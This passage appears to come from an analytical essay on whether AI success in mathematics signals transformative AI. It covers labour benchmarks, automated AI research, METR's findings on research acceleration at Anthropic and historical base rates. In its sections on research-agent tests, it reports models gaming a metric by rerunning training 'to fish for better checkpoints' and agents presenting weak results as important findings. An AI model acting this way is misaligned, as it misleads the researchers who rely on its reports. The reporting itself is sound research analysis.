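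**Simulated workdays.** ORGWorld tests how AI agents handle duties that change during the day, which the RLI and GDPval mostly lack. An agent works through a simulated nine-hour workday and has to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

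### Physical tasks

AI has also made progress with robots, at least in simulation. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, while the other models it listed scored between 27.6% and 39.4%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also says that the new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

These results support the general-improvement hypothesis to some extent, because the same model does mathematics, writes reports and controls a simulated robot. But some physical work is easy to check. A simulator can detect immediately whether a robot has put a part in the right box, and it can run thousands of attempts in parallel without breaking anything. Developers can therefore train robots for some jobs much as they train models to prove theorems, but they have no comparable signal for training robots to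 care for patients.

### Why economic effects lag behind ability

The RLI includes a measure that Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of its projects would fall if AI did each one it could complete for less than the professional charged. Autoflation was close to zero in October 2025. AI has improved a lot since then, but Hong and colleagues observe that its economic effects seem to be growing more slowly than its benchmark results.

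One reason is that work which is nearly good enough may save no time at all. Suppose a firm has AI attempt each project first and gives the failures to a person. It spends c hours checking every result, and saves the T hours a person would have needed in the fraction p of cases where AI succeeds. Leaving aside the price of the AI, this saves time only if

c < p × T.

The median RLI project takes a professional 11.5 hours. If AI succeeds on 2.5% of projects, a firm saves time by trying it first only if checking each result takes less than 17 minutes. At a success rate of 41.3%, checking can take up to four and three-quarter hours. The RLI's graders took 11 minutes on average, but they had the professional's version for comparison. A client who has to find errors such as wrong dimensions without it will need much longer. A modest rise in ability can therefore be enough for AI to start saving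 time instead of wasting it. Hong and colleagues also expect economic effects to grow as AI passes the human standard on one task after another.

Useful AI also takes time to spread. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes a similar argument about fields where mistakes are dangerous.

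Slow economic effects are therefore poor evidence that AI can't do the work. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only on 9 November 2026, so firms have had little time to use a model whose work passes on 41.3% of freelance projects. But these delays in adoption are a good reason to expect transformative AI to arrive later than AI with the necessary abilities.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor and colleagues describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They claim both that AI is much worse at open-ended work today and that it is improving more slowly at it, so the gap is widening.

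There is strong evidence that AI performs worse on open-ended professional work than in mathematics. In the same month that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, no model could do any of Epoch AI's remaining tasks to the standard of an employee. Similarly, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues. But a result from one date can't show whether the gap is growing.

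The RLI has results from two dates, and METR's formula makes it possible to compare them roughly with software. If a model succeeds with probability p on projects that take people t hours, its time horizon is

h = t × 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.6),

where 0.6 is the slope from METR's software tasks. Setting t to the median of 11.5 hours gives the following:

| | Horizon on METR's tasks | Implied horizon on RLI projects | Ratio |
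|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | about 6 minutes | about 20 |
| Best public models (November 2026) | up to 27 hours | about 8 hours | about 3.5 |

On this estimate, the gap between software and freelance projects shrank a great deal in about a year. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a ratio of 3.5 corresponds to a delay of only six or seven months. The gap would still have shrunk if better testing in 2025 had shown that GPT-5 could score 5%, because the ratio would then have been 6, well above 3.5.

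The result is more sensitive to the slope, which nobody has measured for freelance projects. With a slope of 1 instead of 0.6, the ratio would have stayed at about 3. With a slope below 0.6, as OpenAI's figures for its internal work suggest, the gap would have shrunk even more. METR also used harder tasks for its latest estimate, so the two software horizons aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the gap doesn't grow in any of these versions. Kapoor and colleagues published their claim only one day after Anthropic released the 41.3% score.

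Other data are less encouraging. Naam, for example, found slower growth in OpenAI's internal work. Both findings could be correct, because a model can succeed on many more projects without becoming dependable on any particular kind. Sehwag considers reliability the main weakness of the agents tested on the RLI. In Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's leading model rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November tests, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%.

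The data therefore support a large gap in performance but not, in general, a gap in the rate of improvement. AI has probably been catching up on self-contained projects with a clear brief. This is better evidence for the general-improvement hypothesis than any theorem AI has proved, because people judged the results and no automatic check existed. Developers may have trained their models on similar projects, but if such training works without an automatic check, the checkability hypothesis is much weaker.

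Kapoor and colleagues could still be right about messier work, where the goal is unclear, the results take months to appear or success depends on other people. No test of such work has yet run long enough to show a trend. Kapoor's group plans to repeat its open-ended tests regularly as models improve.

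## Whether success in mathematics predicts automated AI research

Success in mathematics could mean that transformative AI is near even if mathematical skill never carries over to messy work. AI would only have to become good at AI research. Automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI with little or no human help, could then produce models that can do everything else.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes the case for this route. His argument has four steps:

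1. AI is already extremely good at well-specified problems, as its results in mathematics show.
2. AI research consists largely of well-specified problems with measurable results.
3. AI will therefore soon do AI research as well as the best people.
4. The resulting speed-up will produce AI that is good at everything, including messy work.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, before the famous proofs appeared. Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes discoveries itself. The sample leans towards people who take the idea seriously, since they were recruited partly from papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took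 part. Interviewees at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

### Proving theorems and improving models

Patel agrees with Toby Ord that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. He replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research depends on them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians care about many conjectures mainly because a proof might lead to new concepts. An AI company cares whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better, and it can use the method without knowing why it works. Working through a long list of training methods could therefore be worth far more than working through a long list of conjectures, which has limited value for mathematics.

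His main example is the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Many had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could carry information across long texts and let more of the training run in parallel. If advances like this come from combining known ideas and persisting until something works, they resemble the October manuscript on the zeta function, which made two existing methods compatible.

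The example relies on hindsight, though. Researchers in 2015 could have combined many other ideas, and most of those combinations would have failed. An AI system that tries them all still needs a practical way to find out which work.

Nobody knows exactly how much of AI research is well specified. Epoch AI made a first attempt to find out by dividing the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. It compiled the list through a literature review and brainstorming, and invites corrections.

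### Who defines the metrics

Cindy Wu objected on X that someone has to define a metric before AI can improve on it. A badly chosen metric is easy to game, meaning the score can rise without improving the thing people wanted. Wu thinks turning vague concepts into metrics that are hard to game is "most of the game of making AGI".

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that pretraining already has such a metric, the loss on text the model hasn't seen. Pachocki uses the same measure to forecast further advances from pretraining. Patel also suggests measures that would work for any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

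The history of reasoning models supports Wu's view. Reasoning models brought most of OpenAI's progress before 2026, while the loss hardly changed. An automated researcher rewarded only for reducing the loss would have gained little reward by developing them, so people had to decide that a different measure was worth pursuing.

But such decisions may be rare. If people choose a new metric every year or two and AI does most of the work in between, research could still go several times faster. Wu's objection is therefore a stronger argument against full automation than against a large speed-up.

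Some of Patel's alternative metrics may also be too hard to be useful for comparing current methods. If every method fails the general relativity test, the results can't show which came closest, just as a model learns nothing from a training problem it never solves. The video game test is more useful because it gives a graded score.

### Whether AI can improve the data

Wu also argued that good metrics depend on data and training environments, which are costly to build. Patel agrees that data matters a great deal. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public pretraining datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers developed these methods without being experts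 in any other subject, so Patel expects AI that can do their job to be able to improve data too.

This reply is convincing for pretraining, where researchers can train a small model on each version of the data and compare the losses. It is less convincing for the later training that teaches models particular kinds of work. Filtering data cannot recover knowledge that nobody wrote down, and a rubric for medical answers is only as good as its author's knowledge of medicine. Cheng and colleagues had to discard nearly all their science questions, largely because the answers were hard to grade.

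### How far computing power limits experiments

The biggest practical difference between mathematics and AI research is probably that testing an idea in AI research usually means training a model, while a failed proof takes little compute beyond what the model used to write it.

The Navier–Stokes effort got around the slowness of a single agent by running about 10,000 at once. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), the OpenAI researcher explains that parallel agents are less efficient because no single agent has all the context, but they save users from waiting years for an answer. In AI research, parallel agents would also compete for chips to run their experiments. A recent Epoch AI test allowed each agent 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to using one specialised chip for 3,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 agents would need 30 million GPU-hours.

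Even a single project can go only so much faster if part of it is waiting. Suppose researchers spend six days writing code and analysing results and four days waiting for training runs. If AI reduced the six days to nothing, the project would still take four days, so it would be only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

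1 / ((1 − f) + f / s),

which can never exceed 1 / (1 − f). A discussion of a post by Kwa on the productivity of Anthropic's researchers reaches the same limit for programming. If half of the job isn't coding, and extra code can't replace that half, even unlimited coding speed can't more than double output.

Researchers can raise this limit by getting more from their chips. AI could help them design smaller experiments, stop failing runs early or make training itself more efficient. Companies can also give research a larger share of their chips. In ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers mentioned a trade-off between using scarce chips for research and for serving customers. One researcher thought that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries.

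The best evidence on how much computing power matters isn't public. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

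### Tests of AI agents as researchers

AI agents have done very well on AI research tasks with a fixed metric. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several evaluations in which agents beat human experts, including one on training small language models faster and one on using weaker models to train stronger ones. These results support the comparison with mathematics, because in these tasks a program scores each attempt and the agent can keep trying.

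*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test from Epoch AI that also had a clear metric but left the choice of method to the agent. Owen and Bye asked two models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

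GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If a useless method's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Lean doesn't have this weakness, because a wrong proof fails however often a model submits it. So AI research can have a clear metric but no reliable checker, unless someone pays for enough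 repeated runs to average out the luck.

Three further attempts suggest that inventing the method wasn't the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. In the third attempt, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result. Owen and Bye still describe progress as exceptionally fast and think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

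**Shadow evaluations.** Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no fixed metric. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, additional credits for experiments, and full web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

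The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. Their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed ideas similar to the human authors', but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get AI reviews of their drafts, and those reviews identified many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

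Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain the failures. The choice of model doesn't seem to either, since Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same faults when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Even anonymous review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Experts often disagree about what counts as good AI research, but they rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is correct.

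**Comparing success rates.** The two studies cover only three research problems, and AI fails at most open problems in mathematics too. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems in its October release. If AI had the same 9% chance on each of the three research problems, it would fail at all of them with probability

0.91³ ≈ 0.75.

We should then expect three failures even if AI were equally good at both subjects. But mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of OpenAI's problems, while human researchers had answered each of the three AI research questions in a single paper. The questions in First Proof are probably a fairer comparison, and the best model answered at least six of the ten in June. If AI had a 60% chance of answering each AI research question, it would fail at all three only 6% of the time. The failures are therefore moderately good evidence that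 AI is worse at AI research than at mathematics of similar difficulty.

### The speed of research at Anthropic

An agent that can't finish a research project alone may still make researchers much faster. In Ernest Ryu's work with ChatGPT, for example, the model produced the steps and he judged them. AI companies' records of their own progress are the best evidence of such a speed-up.

These companies use AI heavily. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. But heavy use doesn't prove faster progress, since researchers may use tokens on experiments they would previously have judged not worth running.

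METR measured progress more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

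The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

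METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast overall, AI's help alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. At the low and high ends of METR's range for the total speedup, AI's help alone would make progress 1.24 and 2.6 times as fast.

The 80% figure is harder to establish than the acceleration, because progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models' scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models, and the likely cause was a new kind of training. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's own large-scale reinforcement learning took effect only in late 2025, when METR's faster period begins. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.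 METR's case that AI is the main cause today depends heavily on evidence that isn't public.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment from Anthropic and openly criticised the redactions, despite recognising that this could affect its future access to companies. Its judgement therefore deserves weight, though less than data that others could reanalyse.

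Anthropic's account has changed in the same direction. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

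The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Models that outsiders can't use may explain part of the surprise, since including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Consistent with the failures in the agent tests, METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". AI is speeding up research mainly by helping people, who still choose the questions and decide when an approach has failed.

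These measurements also make the comparison with mathematics less important. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was useful evidence about AI research before anyone had measured it directly. A forecaster who already accepts that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.8 times as fast learns much less from the proof about whether AI can speed up research.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own research in October. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index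 of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the laboratory, sounded much more enthusiastic. He told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He didn't claim that the process runs without people. Google had released four of the models between 13 October and 18 November.

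Both accounts may be true. AI could have contributed a lot to particular models without changing the long-run trend, or its contribution could have grown since Google collected the data for the October assessment. The companies also have reasons to describe the same facts differently, since finding a large acceleration in a safety assessment creates obligations, while describing one in an interview about new products can impress customers and investors. The October finding is better evidence because it comes from a systematic assessment. It suggests that not every leading company has yet seen an acceleration like Anthropic's, even though they all have models that are extremely good at mathematics.

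### From faster research to messy work

Patel expects automated AI research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-6 (2026), which would be about six times the previous pace. But developers greatly increased computing power over those six years, and automated researchers couldn't build six years' worth of data centres in one.

The pace could rise further if each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.

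Whether it compounds depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose that research now runs at twice the old pace, and that the pace doubles again whenever AI has advanced by what used to take two years. The next doubling takes one year, the following one six months and the one after that three months. The total time approaches

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years,

by which point the pace would in theory be infinite. But if each doubling requires four times as much progress as the one before, the successive waits are one year, two years and four years, and the acceleration fades. One year of faster progress at one company isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

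Even very fast AI research might mainly improve AI at tasks with clear metrics. The checkability hypothesis would then apply to the research as well as to the models. METR's figure of about two is for well-specified tasks, and METR considers the connection to broader ability uncertain. Patel replies that learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer to translate text, but it also generates images well. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use those models in many fields.

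The evidence on transfer partly supports this reply. Training on mathematics improved Huan and colleagues' model in science and programming but hardly in medicine. Remote Labor Index scores rose sharply during 2026, and that index uses projects that only people can grade. Both findings are about work with a fairly complete brief.

Faster AI research can't remove the delay in getting feedback on messier work. A laboratory can try a new training method on a small model overnight, but it takes months to find out whether an AI system has run a hospital ward well. AI would need to learn such jobs from very little experience, as people do. Patel has long argued that today's models are less useful because they lack basic learning abilities. He thinks GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but couldn't work as his video editor.

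His argument therefore depends heavily on whether automated research would find a way for AI to learn quickly on the job. Human or AI researchers can work on making AI learn unfamiliar video games faster, because that speed is easy to measure. But games give frequent, clear feedback, and an AI that learns quickly from such feedback might still learn slowly from a manager's vague complaints.

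## What followed earlier AI successes in a single domain

Several times before 2025, computers did something people associated with high intelligence, and some observers took it as a sign that machines with general intelligence were close. These episodes can supply a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The best-known cases are the Logic Theorist (1956), the four-colour theorem (1976), the Robbins conjecture (1996), chess (1997), Go (2016) and protein structure prediction (2020). Transformative AI has not yet followed any of them.

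### The Logic Theorist and Simon's predictions

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon completed the Logic Theorist in 1956, a program that proved theorems of elementary logic by trial and error, using heuristics (rules of thumb) to decide which steps to try. They gave it 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and it proved 38.

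In November 1957 Simon gave a talk to operations researchers, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He said that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
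- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

Simon and Newell's reasoning resembled today's general-improvement hypothesis. They admitted that computers had so far worked mainly on well-structured problems (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020), but they thought heuristics made it possible for computers to work on "ill-structured problems" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *General AI and the principle of optimism*, 2019). The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell's reply, summarises his charge as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

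Progress soon slowed. Eight years after the predictions, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. The builder of a program that proved geometry theorems had expected machines to prove interesting results in number theory by 1963, but they didn't. In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that none of Simon's four predictions had come true.

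A mechanical procedure specific to logic also worked better than the Logic Theorist. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used one to prove all 52 theorems in under five minutes, without any heuristics. Simon and Newell had treated the Logic Theorist's proofs as evidence for a general theory of problem solving, but the theorems could be proved without one.

Simon never conceded that his predictions had failed. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an exchange of emails, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but 40 years after the talk instead of the ten he had predicted. The date for the theorem depends on how strictly one reads the prediction. A computer helped to prove a famous theorem in 1976, and in 1996 a computer proved a theorem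 by itself, but a fairly obscure one. If the theorem has to be important and the computer has to find the proof, the unit-distance result of May 2026 is a good candidate, 69 years after the talk.

Famous quotations exaggerate how optimistic experts were at the time. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, discusses Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be technically able to do any human work within 20 years. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50. Most early AI papers contained no forecast, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write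 one.

### Two computer proofs

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain at least one of 1,936 arrangements of countries, a number they later cut to 1,476, according to experimentalmath.info. A computer then checked that none of these could occur in a smallest possible counterexample. The Associated Press's *Kenneth Appel dies, used computer on map question* (2013) reports that the calculations took 1,200 hours.

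Appel came to see the computer he used to prove the four color theorem as a partner with almost "an artificial intelligence", according to the obituary *Kenneth I. Appel, Mathematician Who Harnessed Computer Power, Dies at 80*. But the public argument was mostly about proof. The American Mathematical Society's *Colorful Mathematics* says that nobody could verify every step by hand, and that the first version contained errors. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", responded to such worries in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), arguing that the proof needed more use of computers, including a program to check it. Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq in 2005.

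The AI boom in the decade after the proof was unrelated to it. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. By 1986, one of these systems was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about such narrow commercial programs rather than human-level AI.

The Robbins conjecture is a closer parallel to the proofs of 2026, because a program found the decisive argument. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three simple equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. Neither he, the logician Alfred Tarski, nor Tarski's students could prove that they are. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how EQP, a program written at Argonne National Laboratory, proved it after searching for about eight days on one processor.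 Steve Winker had already shown by hand that deriving a simpler condition would be enough to prove the conjecture, and EQP derived that condition by combining equations into new ones.

An unrestricted search would have had far too many possibilities to try. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example in which two short expressions can be matched in 1,044,569 ways, which EQP's main heuristic cut to 139. McCune then used a second program to reproduce the proof in full detail and a third, very simple program to check it, much as mathematicians now use Lean.

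The New York Times covered the result, and a forum post the same day was titled *breakthrough in AI* (Burkhead, 1996). Burkhead was more cautious in the post itself, noting that Boolean algebra is much easier than complex analysis, that people had supplied the conjecture, and that such programs don't write their successors. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* lists only a few theoretical applications of the theorem and no practical ones.

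Ten years later, AI researchers were mostly building statistical programs for particular tasks, and many avoided the name "AI". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McCarthy's 2006 summary of the field's first half-century: "AI was harder than we thought".

The two proofs are weak examples of failed prediction because few people seem to have concluded from either that general AI was near, and those who discussed the Robbins proof saw its limits immediately.

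### Chess, Go and protein structures

Expectations for chess had been far greater. According to a history of early AI quoted by Muehlhauser, researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding great chess would reveal the core of human intellect. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips and scored them with a formula its developers had tuned with grandmasters' help. Mitchell reports that admirers hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution. Within ten years a program on an ordinary computer had beaten another world champion, but programs of this kind could still only play chess.

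Go has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its developers counted Go among "the most challenging of domains". Gary Marcus replied that charades, which is easy for people, would be much harder for AI.

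Of the successes in this class, only AlphaGo was followed within a decade by AI that could do a wide range of intellectual work. By March 2026, AI models were writing software, answering medical questions and solving Erdős problems. Someone who predicted rapid AI progress in 2016 because of AlphaGo would have been right, but most of this breadth came from language models, which owed little to Go. AlphaGo's influence is clearer in mathematics, where AlphaProof used a similar learning method.

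In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, often about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from known structures and compared related proteins from different species. Mitchell includes protein folding among the advances that accompanied renewed optimism about human-level AI. Biologists now use AlphaFold's predictions routinely, and two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Its ten-year outcome won't be known until late 2030.

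### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation, where early programs solved many problems quickly and then stalled. He concluded that AI researchers habitually underestimated how far they had left to go. They assumed that once a computer could do something at all, only technical work remained before it could do it well. Bar-Hillel thought the remaining distance was much greater than the distance already covered. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) calls this mistake the "fallacy of the successful first step".

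Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was too generous. He argued that researchers can call something a first step only if they have a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal, and that the early programs might have been heading in the opposite direction. His brother Stuart compared the programs' makers to someone who claimed that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

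Mitchell argues that people wrongly place narrow and general intelligence on a single continuum, so any impressive program seems to bring general AI closer. Such programs usually lack common sense. She connects this error with a second one, assuming that whatever is hard for people must be hard for machines. Chess and difficult mathematics have turned out to be easier to automate than walking down a crowded pavement, which takes people little thought but depends on abilities that evolved over a very long time.

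Bar-Hillel's warning hardly applies to AI in mathematics any more, since AI has gone from doing mathematics badly to doing it extremely well. But Dreyfus's objection still applies, because nobody has shown that more progress of the same kind would produce an AI that can run a hospital ward.

But the fallacy only makes an inference unproven. It doesn't support Dreyfus's further claim, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI. An AI able to transform the economy would probably be good at mathematics, so success there is at least slight evidence that transformative AI is closer.

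The sceptics' own judgements about particular tasks have also aged badly. Dreyfus doubted that programs could master chess without a human-like awareness of the whole board, but Deep Blue mastered it largely by search. In 1965 he called translation the field's "most unequivocal failure", but in 2021 Mitchell listed it among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines. Mitchell also illustrated the fallacy with descriptions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a "step toward general intelligence". GPT-3's successors now do professional work in many fields, so that description looks much better than the earlier description of Deep Blue.

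### Turning the cases into a rate

If something has never happened in n cases, its observed rate is zero, but a forecast of zero would be absurd after only five or six. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by treating every possible rate p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely before any cases are known. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging p with these chances as weights gives

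∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With s successes the estimate is (s + 1) / (n + 2).

Five of the six cases are at least ten years old, and transformative AI followed none of them within that time. The rule therefore gives a probability of 1/7, or about 14%, that it will arrive within ten years of the next such success. Other follow-up periods give other answers:

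| Follow-up period | Cases old enough to count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6 | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| 10 years | 5 | 1/7 ≈ 14% |
| 20 years | 4 | 1/6 ≈ 17% |
| 30 years | 3 | 1/5 = 20% |

The estimates rise with the length of the period, as they should, but only because fewer cases are old enough to count for the longer periods. If all six successes had happened before 1990, the estimate would be 12.5% in every row.

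The choice of cases matters as much. Using only the three mathematical ones gives a ten-year probability of 20%. Three other cases are also old enough to include: Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which beat a former Connecticut champion, the expert systems of the 1980s, and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Adding them to the original five gives 1/10, or 10%. The estimate also depends on how the outcome is defined. If it were "AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work", Go would arguably count as a success, and one success in five cases gives 2/7, or 29%.

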